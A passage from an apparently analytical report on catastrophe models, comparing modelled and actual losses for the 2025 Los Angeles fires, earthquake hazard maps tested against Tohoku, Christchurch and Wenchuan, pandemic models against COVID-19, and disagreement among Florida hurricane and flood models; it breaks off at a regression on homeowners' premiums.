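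### The 2025 Los Angeles fires and other secondary perils

Insurers use the term "secondary perils" for wildfires, floods and severe thunderstorms, which usually cost less per event than the largest hurricanes and earthquakes but happen more often. In January 2025 the Palisades and Eaton fires destroyed more than 16,000 structures around Los Angeles. Modelling firms gave these estimates of the insured loss within weeks:

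| Firm | Estimate |
|---|---|
| RMS | $20–30 billion |
| KCC | close to $28 billion |
| Verisk | $28–35 billion |
| CoreLogic | $35–45 billion |

Carrier Management (2025) reported KCC's figure, and Insurance Journal's *Verisk Estimates Insured Losses for Palisades and Eaton Fires* (2025) reported the others. Swiss Re later put the loss at $40 billion, which only CoreLogic's range includes. Swiss Re's figure is still an estimate because homeowners can take years to rebuild and settle their claims.

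Verisk's estimate left out smoke damage, according to another article in Carrier Management (2025). When RMS staff visited the area, they found streets lined with carpets and mattresses from houses that had not burned. Claims for one such house often ran to tens of thousands of dollars. But RMS included smoke damage and still had the lowest range, so smoke cannot explain all of the difference between the firms' estimates. Verisk also warned in *Southern California Fires* (2025) that its figure did not explicitly include some other costs, such as bringing older buildings up to current codes.

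In its *2025 catastrophe review*, Moody's RMS kept its range of $20 billion to $30 billion and wrote that its visit had validated the model's assumptions about how fires spread and how firefighters stop them. The visit may well support those assumptions, but it doesn't show that the model's total is right. Verisk wrote in 2026 that the fires fell "within the modeled range". If Verisk means that its event set includes fires as costly as these, that is again only weak evidence about how often such fires happen.

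California used to bar insurers from using catastrophe models to set wildfire rates. Private insurers declined to renew more than a million policies in a few years, and many homeowners turned to the state-backed FAIR Plan. In 2025 the state began accepting wildfire models, starting with Verisk's. Insurers can now set prices using modelled losses, so errors in the models will affect homeowners' premiums more directly.

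No hurricane struck the continental United States in 2025, but Swiss Re still counted $107 billion of insured losses from natural catastrophes worldwide. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the total was down from $141 billion in 2024 but above $100 billion for the sixth year in a row. It also reported that secondary perils caused a record 92% of the 2025 losses, including $51 billion from severe thunderstorms. Aon's *Severe Convective Storms Now the Costliest Insured Peril of the 21st Century* (2026) puts the 2025 total higher, at $127 billion.

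These losses were not unusually large by the industry's expectations. Haegeli, Grollimund and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Natural catastrophes in 2025* that the long-term trend implies losses of $140 billion for 2025 and $148 billion for 2026. Reinsurers' losses have stayed within their catastrophe budgets for three years, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*. One possible reason is that many thunderstorms are too small to trigger reinsurance, so the insurers that sell directly to the public bear most of the cost.

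Verisk's models give a still higher long-run average, $171 billion a year. Actual losses over the last ten years averaged $134 billion a year, adjusted for inflation and growth in property. The long-run average includes rare years with enormous losses, which a ten-year period can miss, so the gap doesn't show that the models' estimates are too high. Verisk estimates that each year has a 5% chance of costing at least $309 billion, which means that ten years have a 60% chance of including no such year.

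Verisk also calculates that its models cover the perils and regions behind 94% of the world's insured catastrophe losses from 2016 to 2025. This suggests that large losses from perils or places with no model, like those from the Thailand floods, are now rare. But the 94% includes losses from any event of a kind that Verisk models, even if its estimate for that event was incomplete. The Los Angeles fires presumably count as covered, although Verisk's estimate left out smoke damage.

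## Tohoku, Christchurch and Wenchuan as tests of earthquake hazard maps

Earthquake hazard maps allow a better test of modelled frequencies than the losses from a single disaster, because governments publish the maps and each one forecasts shaking at thousands of places. Engineers use the maps to write building codes, and earthquake catastrophe models rely on the same kind of calculation as the maps. Between 2008 and 2011, earthquakes in China, Japan and New Zealand shook places much harder than the maps had indicated, and some seismologists concluded that the method itself was wrong.

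### How seismologists make a hazard map

The method, called probabilistic seismic hazard assessment, dates from 1968. To estimate how hard one site could shake, seismologists take five steps:

1. They list the sources of earthquakes that could affect the site, including known faults and wider zones for earthquakes on unmapped ones.
2. They estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each size, often using the law that makes each one-point increase in magnitude about ten times rarer.
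3. They set a maximum magnitude for each source, and give anything larger a rate of zero.
4. They use a ground-motion equation to find the chance that each earthquake would shake the site harder than a chosen level.
5. They multiply each earthquake's annual rate by that chance and add up the results.

Suppose the chosen level is 30% of the acceleration of gravity, and three kinds of earthquake could affect a town:

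| Earthquake | Annual rate | Chance of exceeding the level | Rate × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7.5, offshore | 0.025 | 4% | 0.0010 |
| Magnitude 7, nearby fault | 0.001 | 60% | 0.0006 |
| Magnitude 5 to 6.5, unmapped faults | 0.02 | 2.5% | 0.0005 |

The total is 0.0021 a year, or once every 476 years, which gives a 10% chance in 50 years. Many maps, including the GEM Foundation's *Global Seismic Hazard Map* (2026), show the level of shaking that has this probability at each place.

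Now suppose that the offshore fault can also produce a magnitude 9 earthquake every 600 years, with a 90% chance of exceeding the level. This adds 0.0015 to the total and cuts the return period to 278 years. If the seismologists had set the maximum magnitude at 8, they would have left this earthquake out. The error would matter even more to an insurer with policies along the whole coast, because a magnitude 9 earthquake could damage all of it at once.

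### What the maps assumed, and what happened

| Earthquake | Official map or model | What happened | Insured loss (rough industry estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenchuan, China, 2008 | Shaking below 16% of gravity at the 500-year level | Magnitude 7.9, more than 80,000 deaths | Under $1 billion |
| Christchurch, New Zealand, February 2011 | Much weaker shaking, even over 10,000 years | Magnitude 6.3 aftershock of an earthquake on an unrecognised fault | $12–17 billion |
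| Tohoku, Japan, March 2011 | Largest earthquakes between magnitude 7 and 8 | Magnitude 9, more than 19,000 dead or missing | $35–40 billion |

**Tohoku.** The Pacific plate slides beneath northern Japan at the Japan Trench. Government seismologists gave one part of the trench a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years. They divided the trench into segments and assumed the segments would not break together, which kept their estimate of the maximum magnitude low. In March 2011, five segments broke at once. The earthquake released about 150 times the energy of the expected one and sent a tsunami over 10-metre sea walls.

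*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) traces the low maximum magnitude to research from 1980 that compared the largest known earthquakes on the world's trenches and found magnitude 9 only where a young plate was sinking quickly. This seemed to make physical sense, because a young plate is more buoyant and might grip the plate above it more tightly. But seismologists have been able to measure such large earthquakes reliably only since about 1950, and fewer than one happens per decade worldwide, so the record for many trenches was too short to establish the largest earthquake possible there. In 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra reached magnitude 9.3 on a trench where the theory predicted a maximum of about 8, and the pattern disappeared once researchers had better data.

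In Tohoku itself, geologists had also found traces of a huge tsunami from the year 869, and satellite measurements showed strain building up between the plates. The mapmakers had not yet used this evidence in 2011. Japan's current maps include a Tohoku-type earthquake.

According to Stein and colleagues, the map put the chance of damaging shaking within 30 years below 0.1%, or about once in 30,000 years. Such shaking occurred within two years of the map's publication. Bad luck could explain strong shaking that a map treats as unlikely, but not a magnitude 9 earthquake that the model had ruled out.

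Before the Wenchuan earthquake, mapmakers rated the Longmenshan fault in Sichuan as low hazard because it moves by only 1 to 3 millimetres a year and instruments had recorded few earthquakes on it. But the fault had apparently gone about a thousand years without a large earthquake, long enough to build up the strain for one of about magnitude 8.

A low rating on a 500-year map may be correct for such a slow fault. At 2 millimetres a year, the fault would take 2,000 years to build up four metres of movement. One earthquake every 2,000 years is an annual rate of 0.0005, less than a quarter of the 0.0021 that defines the map's 475-year level. Smaller or more distant earthquakes could then largely determine the shaking shown on the map. The danger from the fault should be visible on a 2,500-year map, because its rate of 0.0005 is above the 0.0004 that defines that level.

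In September 2010 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake broke a fault in New Zealand that seismologists had not recognised. A magnitude 6.3 aftershock in February 2011 did far more damage in Christchurch. Stein and Friedrich (2014) report that the aftershock shook the city much harder than the hazard map had predicted for the next 10,000 years.

When seismologists make hazard maps, they usually count only the largest earthquake in each cluster, according to *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* (Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito, 2023). The maps therefore leave out most aftershocks, even though a large earthquake makes further shaking nearby much more likely for a time.

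Christchurch also suffered from liquefaction, in which shaking makes wet, sandy soil behave like a liquid. Houses sank and tilted, and the government bought about 8,000 properties on the worst land. A map of shaking doesn't show where soil will liquefy, so a catastrophe model needs to calculate that separately or it will miss much of the damage.

### Flawed maps or expected surprises

Stein and colleagues argue that these failures were part of a wider pattern. The 2010 Haiti earthquake occurred on a fault that a 2001 map had rated as low hazard. In North Africa, a 1999 global map showed the highest hazard around the site of a 1980 earthquake, but the next two large earthquakes struck areas that the map rated as low hazard. Stein and colleagues also cite Kossobokov and Nekrasova, who compared the global map with the large earthquakes that followed it and found that the shaking was often much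 stronger than the map had indicated, especially in earthquakes above magnitude 7.5. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2016) object that governments and industry have used the method for almost 50 years even though no objective test has validated it.

Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) reply in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* that the critics misunderstood the maps. The critics had pointed out that Japan's deadliest recent earthquakes occurred in areas with relatively low probabilities. The Japanese map shows the chance of strong shaking at each place, not where earthquakes will start, and strong shaking must sometimes occur where its probability is low. If a 475-year map is right, shaking should exceed the mapped level at about 10% of places in any 50 years.

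Even a perfect hazard map can look bad if researchers examine only the places that shook hard. Suppose 1,000 towns have accurate 475-year maps. After 50 years, about 100 of them will have shaken harder than their mapped level. A researcher who studies only those 100 towns will find a failure every time, even though about 100 in 1,000 is the number to expect if the maps are right.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that Kossobokov and Nekrasova's comparison has this selection bias, because it starts with large earthquakes that happened. The bias is worst in quiet regions, where a strong earthquake will look like a failure of the map even if the map is correct. *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (Vanneste, Stein and colleagues, 2018) simulated earthquakes in two imaginary regions with accurate maps. Shaking from a magnitude 6 earthquake exceeded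 the mapped 500-year level at about 12% of sites in the quiet region, but at 0.24% in the active one, where the mapped level was already high.

### Testing the maps at every site

In *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps*, Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016) avoided this bias by including sites across the whole country. They compared Japan's 2008 maps with the strongest known shaking at each site from 1498 to 2007. They also made a uniform map, which gave every site the median value from the official map, and 10,000 random maps by shuffling the official values among the sites.

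If a 475-year map is correct, shaking should exceed the mapped level at 1 − exp(−510/475), or 66%, of sites over 510 years. It did so at 27% of sites. Across Japan as a whole, this map therefore seemed to show too much hazard, although critics had complained that the maps showed too little.

The researchers scored each map in two ways. The exceedance error is the gap between the expected and actual share of sites, and the squared misfit is the average squared difference between mapped and observed shaking. Lower scores are better. Brooks (2019), in *Assessing the Performance of Earthquake Hazard Maps*, gives these results for the 475-year map:

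| Map | Exceedance error | Squared misfit | Exceedance error with Tohoku | Squared misfit with Tohoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Uniform | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The smaller exceedance errors of the uniform and random maps don't show that they were better guides to where the danger was. The official map was too high at most sites, and replacing its values with the median happened to raise the share of exceedances from 27% to 36%. The official map had the smallest misfit because it better separated the places that had shaken hard from those that had not. The test is therefore evidence against Geller's claim that seismologists can't reliably tell which parts of Japan are more dangerous, but the evidence is weak because the mapmakers already knew about many of the past earthquakes.

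Other countries' maps also seemed too high. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, collected these comparisons, along with the one for Japan:

| Country or state | Return period of map | Years of records | Expected share of sites exceeded | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 475 years | 162 | 29% | 6% |
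| Nepal | 475 years | 379 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 475 years | 507 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 2,500 years | 1,008 | 33% | 3% |

Salditch and colleagues think most of the gap between modeled and recorded shaking comes from how the two are compared. Older records describe what people felt and which buildings fell, while the models calculate acceleration or velocity. The equation researchers use to convert one into the other works well for average shaking but gives results that are too high for stronger shaking. The error can be as large as a full step on the intensity scale (Salditch and Stein, 2024, *Why Seismic Hazard Models Appear to Overpredict Historical Shaking Observations*).

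Correcting the equation in California closed 40% to 70% of the gap. Salditch and colleagues, including Stein, who had led the earlier criticism, conclude that there is no evidence of a systematic problem with the models. But the correction leaves a gap of about 7 to 13 percentage points in California, and they infer that it would help elsewhere but did not test it there.

Instrument records avoid most of this conversion problem but cover much less time. Cito, Vitale and Iervolino (2024), in *Territorial exceedance of probabilistic seismic hazard from ShakeMap data*, used estimates of the shaking across Italy from 2008 to 2019. Shaking was expected to exceed the 475-year level in about 2.5% of the country over those 12 years. The estimated share was only 0.3% to 0.9%, depending on the model and the measure of shaking. The maps may overstate the hazard, or Italy may have had less strong shaking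 than usual in that period.

Iervolino and colleagues tested the same three models against a longer record, from 143 Italian stations that operated between 1973 and 2019. Two of the maps can differ by more than 35% at L'Aquila, a city in a high-hazard area, but the researchers could hardly distinguish the models even with almost 50 years of data.

The fairest tests of a hazard map use shaking that happened after seismologists made it. In *A comparison of USGS National Seismic Hazard Maps with observed ground motions*, Mak and Schorlemmer compared four versions of the US map with records that were mostly from later years. The forecasts of peak acceleration were generally consistent with the records, but the forecasts of slower shaking in California seemed too high.

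Brooks tested one-year maps that the US Geological Survey made to cover earthquakes caused by oil and gas operations in the central and eastern United States. The 2016 map did better than any other map in the thesis. The 2017 map did worse because it predicted much more shaking than occurred, and simulations showed that the difference was very unlikely to be chance. Companies had probably reduced the amount of waste water they pumped underground.

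*Testing characteristic magnitude distributions in modern PSHA models* (Page, Milner and Field, August 2026) looked at the frequency of large earthquakes instead of shaking. In some regions, the latest model for the western United States gives large earthquakes a higher rate than the number of small ones would suggest. The paper compared the model with 93 years of records. In those regions, the model predicted more large earthquakes than had happened, and the difference was outside its own confidence bounds. This is the opposite of the error at Tohoku, where the model left out the largest earthquake.

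### How much data could settle the dispute

Vanneste and colleagues also calculated how large an error in a map must be for researchers to detect it. They produced 10,000 histories of shaking for each of their two regions and compared them with accurate maps. The test area covered about 70,000 square kilometres. After 50 years in the quiet region, shaking had exceeded the 500-year level at an average of 10% of sites, as expected, but the share in a single history ranged from almost zero to 90%.

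With so much variation, researchers could not reliably detect from 50 years of records in the quiet region that a map was 93% too low or 200% too high. In the active region, which had 100 times as many earthquakes, they could detect a map that was more than about 20% too low or 30% too high. Detecting a 25% error there would take about 75 years. Testing a real map would take longer, because the simulation left out the very largest earthquakes and assumed that seismologists had everything else right.

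Cito and colleagues estimate that testing a hazard map at a single site would take several thousand years. As with catastrophe models, pooling results from many regions can partly make up for a short record. Ten active regions with independent earthquakes might provide about as much evidence in a decade as one region would in a century. Researchers would need to measure the shaking with instruments and count every site, including those where nothing happened.

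Even a good test of ordinary shaking would leave the maximum magnitude uncertain, because a century of records would probably miss an earthquake that a trench produces every 500 years. Without older evidence such as tsunami deposits, seismologists could assume that every major trench can produce a magnitude 9 earthquake, but this might overstate the risk on some of them.

Insurers face a similar choice when they decide which faults could break together. According to the GEM Foundation, Moody's showed at a 2026 workshop that treating faults off Portugal as connected can change estimates of rare, very costly earthquakes.

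## Pandemic models and COVID-19

The course of a pandemic depends on how people respond to it, unlike the energy an earthquake releases. Modelling firms nevertheless built pandemic models on the same template as their models of earthquakes and hurricanes. RMS had an influenza model by 2006, and AIR announced one in 2013. Metabiota, a company that specialised in disease risk, published results from its model in 2017. These models gave insurers a reasonable idea of how many people a pandemic might kill. But many of the insured losses from COVID-19 came from lockdowns and cancelled events, which the RMS and AIR models left out.

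### Simulating an outbreak

The event set is a list of simulated outbreaks. For each one, the modeller draws a place of origin and the properties of the pathogen, mainly how easily it spreads and how often it kills. Epidemiologists measure spread with the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. According to AIR Worldwide's *Modeling a Modern Day Spanish Flu Pandemic*, R₀ is about 1.3 for seasonal influenza, and median estimates for the 1918 pandemic range from 1.8 to 2.48. A single case leads to about 14 new cases in the tenth round of infection if R₀ is 1.3, and to 1,024 if it is 2.

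The spread slows as people become immune. In the simplest model, everyone is equally likely to meet and nobody changes their behaviour. The share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, then solves this equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R₀ · z)

The answer is 42% for an R₀ of 1.3 and 80% for an R₀ of 2.

Commercial models divide the world into many connected populations. AIR's program moved infected people between them by air travel and local commuting. It also allowed for antiviral drugs, travel restrictions and a vaccine that arrived after about six months. The exposure is people and their insurance policies, and age and access to health care take the place of a building's construction and roof type. RMS took a similar approach, and its 2006 model had more than 1,800 scenarios.

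Suppose an insurer has sold a million people $100,000 of life cover each, and a disease kills 0.3% of those it infects. If R₀ is 2, about 2,400 customers die and the insurer owes $240 million. If people avoid each other from the start and bring R₀ down to 1.3, about 1,270 die and the insurer owes $127 million.

### Modelled and actual deaths

In 2013, AIR used its model to estimate that the 1918 virus would kill 21 to 33 million people in a world with modern medicine and air travel, including 188,000 to 337,000 in the United States. AIR gave that death rate a return period of 100 to 200 years in the United States and Britain. According to Milliman's *Pandemic risk modelling*, some of the studies behind European insurers' own capital models used the same return period for the 1918 pandemic.

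The return period of the 1918 pandemic can differ greatly depending on whether the modeller estimates the chance of a similar virus or a similar death rate. Madhav, who wrote AIR's article and later moved to Metabiota, put the annual chance of an influenza pandemic matching the 1918 death rate below 0.02%, or less than once in 5,000 years. A death rate that high would mean at least 80 million deaths today.

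Metabiota's 2017 model gave a 1% annual chance of an influenza pandemic that killed nearly 6 million people or more. In 2016 AIR Worldwide described a simulated influenza pandemic that killed 23 million people and had a return period of about 100 years. By then AIR's event set also covered eight other kinds of pathogen, and the company's *AIR Pandemic Model* lists coronaviruses among them.

Governments reported 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, but many countries missed a large share. The World Health Organization therefore estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected from earlier trends. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) uses these estimates to infer how many people the disease killed directly.

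| Estimate | Deaths worldwide |
|---|---|
| Metabiota, 100-year influenza pandemic | nearly 6 million |
| AIR, simulated pandemic at about 100 years | 23 million |
| COVID-19, reported deaths, 2020–21 | 5.4 million |
| COVID-19, direct deaths, 2020–21 | 11–12 million |
| COVID-19, excess deaths, 2020–21 | 14.8 million |

The actual toll was between the two firms' figures. An insurer using either model in 2019 would have known that a new virus could plausibly kill millions of people. But, as with Hurricane Andrew, a single event can't show whether the modelled frequency was right.

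AIR was less accurate about where people would die. Its 100-year event killed about 293,000 people in the United States. The published version of the study by Madhav and colleagues gives US excess deaths of 28 per 10,000 people, or more than 900,000. That is about three times as many US deaths as in AIR's event, although worldwide deaths were a third lower than in the event. In 2013 AIR had expected death rates of only 0.08% to 0.09% in rich countries, partly because of modern medicine. Its influenza model assumed that antivirals would be available immediately, but doctors had no proven antiviral for COVID-19 when it began to spread.

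Solvency II's standard formula uses a simpler test. Life insurers must hold enough capital for 15 extra deaths per 10,000 insured people in one year. The World Health Organization's estimates cover two years, so they need halving for a rough comparison:

| Region | Excess deaths per 10,000, 2020–21 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| World | 19 | 9.5 |
| North Atlantic | 18 | 9 |
| United States | 28 | 14 |
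| Central and Eastern Europe | 59 | 29.5 |

Central and Eastern Europe, which here includes countries outside the EU, had about twice as many deaths as the test allows for. This doesn't prove that the test is too weak. The test applies to insured people, who are usually younger and healthier than the population as a whole, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people.

### How often to expect a similar pandemic

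Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used historical records instead of simulated outbreaks. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, including 182 with a known duration and death toll. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had ended many of them. They calculated each epidemic's intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the results.

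The shape parameter was 1.40, which means the tail is extremely heavy. Among the worst epidemics, doubling the intensity reduces the probability by only about 39%. A curve with a shape parameter above 1 has no finite average, so an insurer could not use it to calculate an expected loss without setting an upper limit.

Marani and colleagues combined this curve with the number of epidemics from 2000 to 2019. They estimated that a pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19, which was then killing about 2.5 million people a year by official counts, occurs every 59 years on average. To account for how many people might have died without lockdowns and other restrictions, they also multiplied the deaths by eight, the highest multiplier that earlier modelling had found for some countries, and got a return period of 209 years. Their headline figure, a 38% chance of experiencing a similar pandemic in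 a 100-year lifetime, is based on the 209-year return period. With 59 years, the chance would be 82%.

Madhav and colleagues instead simulated the next year 100,000 times, with influenza viruses and coronaviruses spreading through today's population. They estimate a 2% to 3% annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. But on their own curve, that range corresponds to about 20 to 35 million deaths, and a pandemic with 11 to 12 million direct deaths has an annual chance of about 4%. On Marani and colleagues' curve, a pandemic with 11 to 12 million deaths over two years would occur roughly once a century.

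| Estimate | Deaths used for COVID-19 | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues | Official count | 59 years |
| Marani and colleagues | Eight times the official count | 209 years |
| Marani and colleagues' curve | 11–12 million over two years | roughly 100 years |
| Madhav and colleagues, as stated | Not a single figure | 33–50 years |
| Madhav and colleagues' curve | 11–12 million | about 25 years |

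Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measure an epidemic. If an epidemic kills a million people a year for ten years, Marani and colleagues count it as a million deaths a year, while Madhav and colleagues count it as ten million deaths. Marani and colleagues also assume that epidemics before 1945 are a good guide to the relative frequency of mild and severe ones today, whereas Madhav and colleagues rely on their simulation of modern travel, medicine and government responses.

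Each group's confidence interval is far narrower than the gap between the two groups' estimates. Marani and colleagues' interval of 55 to 64 years accounts for errors in the historical death tolls, but not for the choice of method. Madhav and colleagues estimate that a 100-year pandemic would kill 68 million people, with an interval of 58 to 80 million. They acknowledge that this interval covers only the error from simulating a limited number of years.

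Their new estimates are also much higher than Metabiota's. The estimated average annual toll from pandemic influenza rose from about 230,000 deaths in the 2017 model to 1.6 million in the 2023 model, although Madhav led the work on both. The researchers had added new data, corrected for unreported deaths and updated the population figures. The real risk of influenza is unlikely to have grown sevenfold in six years, so most of the increase probably came from these changes to the model.

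The historical record gives some reason to doubt the higher estimates. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) counts six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that would each have killed 2 to 6 million people in today's population. The 1918 pandemic was much worse. Madhav and colleagues' curve implies that a pandemic with at least 5.6 million deaths should occur every 20 years, or about 15 times in 300 years. However, their model includes coronaviruses, and they cite evidence that diseases now pass from animals to humans more often. An insurer who accepts the higher figure is therefore assuming that the historical record understates today's risk.

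### What COVID-19 cost insurers

The first estimates of the insured loss were too high. In May 2020 the London insurance market Lloyd's expected COVID-19 to cost the world's non-life insurers $107 billion in claims that year (*COVID-19 will see historic losses across the global insurance industry*, 2020). By June 2021 companies had reported $37.4 billion in losses and reserves (Reinsurance News, *COVID-19 insurer & reinsurer loss reports*). That year Aon gave a best estimate of $40 billion to $60 billion, but warned that the final figure could be closer to $100 billion (*COVID-19 losses per geography and risk class*, 2021). The broker Howden estimated about $44 billion (Allianz, *Covid-19 losses settle, but pandemic effects linger*, 2022).

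The drop occurred partly because claims on workers' compensation, mortgage and credit insurance were much lower than insurers had expected, according to a report by the rating agency A.M. Best described by Meckbach (2021). Government loans and wage subsidies probably helped by keeping many businesses from defaulting.

While claims were still coming in, the bank UBS estimated the losses on several types of non-life insurance. Intelligent Insurer's *How COVID-19 insured losses map across to company exposures* gives these ranges:

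| Type of insurance | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Business interruption | $7–22 billion |
| Trade credit, which covers unpaid bills | $8–16 billion |
| Event cancellation | $5–7 billion |
| Workers' compensation | $4–6 billion |
| Travel | $2–3 billion |

Of these five, the RMS and AIR models estimated only workers' compensation. The other four make up more than 80% of the total at either end of the range.

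The modelling firms had been open about these gaps. In 2016 AIR told clients that its model left out event cancellation, travel and liability claims, and that fear of infection could cause economic damage far larger than the insured losses. In 2017 Metabiota's researchers named fear as a main cause of economic damage, but their exceedance curve counted only deaths. After COVID-19 began, RMS's *Drivers of Pandemic Risk* said that the firm was working on modelling business and economic disruption.

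Business interruption losses also depended on the wording of each policy. Many policies cover only losses from physical damage to property, which the virus did not cause. But some British policies covered losses after an outbreak of a notifiable disease within a set distance, often 25 miles. Insurers argued that local cases had not caused the losses, because the government would have imposed a national lockdown anyway. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, brought a test case against eight insurers, and in January 2021 the Supreme Court ruled largely in favour of policyholders. It held that every case of the disease had contributed equally to the lockdown, so the local cases counted as a cause of the losses. An insurer could not have known beforehand whether it would have to pay, even with a perfect forecast of infections.

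Insurers' investments fell at the same time. In May 2020, Lloyd's estimated this loss at $96 billion, almost as much as the expected claims. Share prices recovered within months, so much of the loss was probably temporary, but an insurer that had to sell investments to pay claims would have made its own loss permanent. RMS had warned of this in 2006, according to Claims Journal's *Insurers Should Expect Next Influenza Pandemic to be Severe, Experts Say* (2006).

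Claims for deaths and illness lasted longer than the other losses. In February 2022 the reinsurer Munich Re expected another €300 million of life and health claims that year but no significant new losses in its other lines of business (Dyson, 2022). *Building a New Frontier in Pandemic Risk Modeling Post COVID-19* (Moody's RMS, 2023) describes how RMS later changed its model so that immunity wears off, which produces several waves of infection and spreads a pandemic's losses over several years.

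### Losses from the response

Before 2020, the models included some human responses as ways to reduce losses. AIR Worldwide's *Going Viral* (2016) includes travel restrictions and containment, along with vaccines, among the measures that limit the spread of disease. But the same measures can increase other insured losses. In the life insurance example, avoiding contact saved the insurer $113 million. If the insurer had also covered 500 concerts for $1 million each, cancelling them all would have cost it $500 million.

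A modeller can't estimate these losses from the number of deaths. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, partly because their precautions also prevented deaths from other causes. But Australia and New Zealand closed their borders, and Japan postponed the Tokyo Olympics by a year. A model that calculated business losses from local deaths, as hurricane models calculate them from physical damage, would have estimated almost no loss in these countries.

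A modeller would need to estimate when governments will close businesses, how long the closures will last and how much people will stay home by choice to include such losses. COVID-19 provides data from many countries, but their governments were reacting to the same virus and copying each other. Madhav and colleagues warn that responses to a much deadlier pandemic could be very different. Governments might impose mass quarantines that save more lives than the model assumes, or society might collapse and many more people might die.

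Lockdowns also close businesses in many countries at once, so a reinsurer can't offset losses in one place with premiums from another, as it can with Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, considered the life and health risks of a pandemic like COVID-19 insurable. But the association's *In the pandemic, insurers can absorb customer health and life claims* (2020) calculates that insurers would have to collect business interruption premiums for 150 years to cover the world's projected loss of output in 2020 alone.

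## Comparing models with each other and reviewing them

Defensible models can disagree widely, as the estimates of pandemic frequency did. Modellers call this disagreement "model uncertainty" when the models use nearly the same data. It is easiest to measure for Florida hurricanes, because the state publishes each approved model's results for the same types of house in each ZIP code.

### Seven models of the same storms

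Heitfield, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, collected these results for the seven hurricane models that Florida had approved for use in 2019 and 2021. Each result is a loss cost, the average annual loss per dollar of property with no deductible. For each ZIP code, Heitfield divided the standard deviation of the seven loss costs by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, averaged 34% in 2019 and 31% in 2021. In 2021 it ranged from 15% in the ZIP code where the models agreed most to 62% where they agreed least.

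The average loss cost in 2021 was $4.25 per $1,000 of property, or $1,700 a year for a $400,000 house. Suppose the seven models' estimates for this house were $950, $1,200, $1,500, $1,700, $1,900, $2,200 and $2,450. The mean would be $1,700 and the coefficient of variation 31%. The highest estimate can therefore be more than two and a half times the lowest even when the models disagree by an ordinary amount.

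The models broadly agree on which parts of Florida are dangerous, but less closely than one might expect. In a couple of models, risk changes steeply between the north and south of the state, while in others it changes gradually. They also differ on how much safer inland areas are. The lowest estimates for the riskiest quarter of ZIP codes are similar to the average estimates for the next riskiest quarter.

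Heitfield attributes these differences mainly to modellers' judgement at each stage of the calculation, since all seven firms start from the same storm record and have similar information about where the houses are. Heitfield bases this conclusion on the models' documentation and doesn't measure how much each stage contributes. The argument is stronger for the storms than for the damage, because the modellers fit their damage curves partly to different insurers' claims.

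The 31% spread leaves out any error that all the models share, so it doesn't measure the total uncertainty. If the last century happened to bring Florida unusually few strong storms, all seven estimates could be too low and still agree with each other. Comparing the models can show that some of them must be badly wrong, if their estimates differ widely, but it can't show that any of them is right.

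The models diverge even more on rare losses. *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (Weinkle and Pielke, 2017) examined five of Florida's wind models. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) reports that the 95% confidence bands for the 100-year loss ran from $33 billion to $192 billion across those five models.

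Weinkle and Pielke call the models "politically stylized views" of hurricane risk. They argue that science offers many conflicting theories, and that modellers choose among them partly by which outcomes they prefer. The spread of results supports the claim that modellers' choices matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence about their motives, since two modellers with no stake in the answer could also choose differently. It would be better evidence if vendors' choices consistently moved their estimates in the direction their customers wanted.

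Flood models can differ much more than wind models. Dusseau and colleagues compared three that modellers had submitted to Florida's commission:

| Flood model | Average annual loss per $1,000 of property |
|---|---|
| Aon | $2.20 |
| Florida public model | $1.81 |
| KCC | $0.17 |

KCC's figure is less than a tenth of the public model's. One reason is that KCC's curve caps damage from 15 feet of inland flooding at 57% of a building's value, compared with 72% to 74% for the other two. But this would lower KCC's losses by only about a fifth at that depth. Dusseau and colleagues think KCC's simpler method of estimating storm surge also contributes.

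Even Aon and the public model, whose statewide figures are close, often disagree about individual places. One model's results accounted for only 47% of the variation between ZIP codes in the other's results. For Aon and KCC, the figure was 10%. In some ZIP codes, one model's loss rate was close to zero while another's was almost $100 per $1,000.

Models can therefore match total losses well and still estimate a single neighbourhood's losses poorly. The three models that the federal flood insurance programme uses for pricing gave an average loss of $1.80 per $1,000 of cover, excluding anything rarer than a 150-year loss. Dusseau and colleagues calculated $1.74 from the programme's claims since 1978, a difference of less than 4%. But claims since 2000 give $2.37, so the close match depends partly on the choice of period.

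### What disagreement costs homeowners

Heitfield also tested whether homeowners pay more where the models disagree. The premiums came from the US Treasury and covered 560 ZIP codes, home to 76% of Floridians. The basic equation was:

ln(premium) = β · ln(coefficient of variation) + other factors

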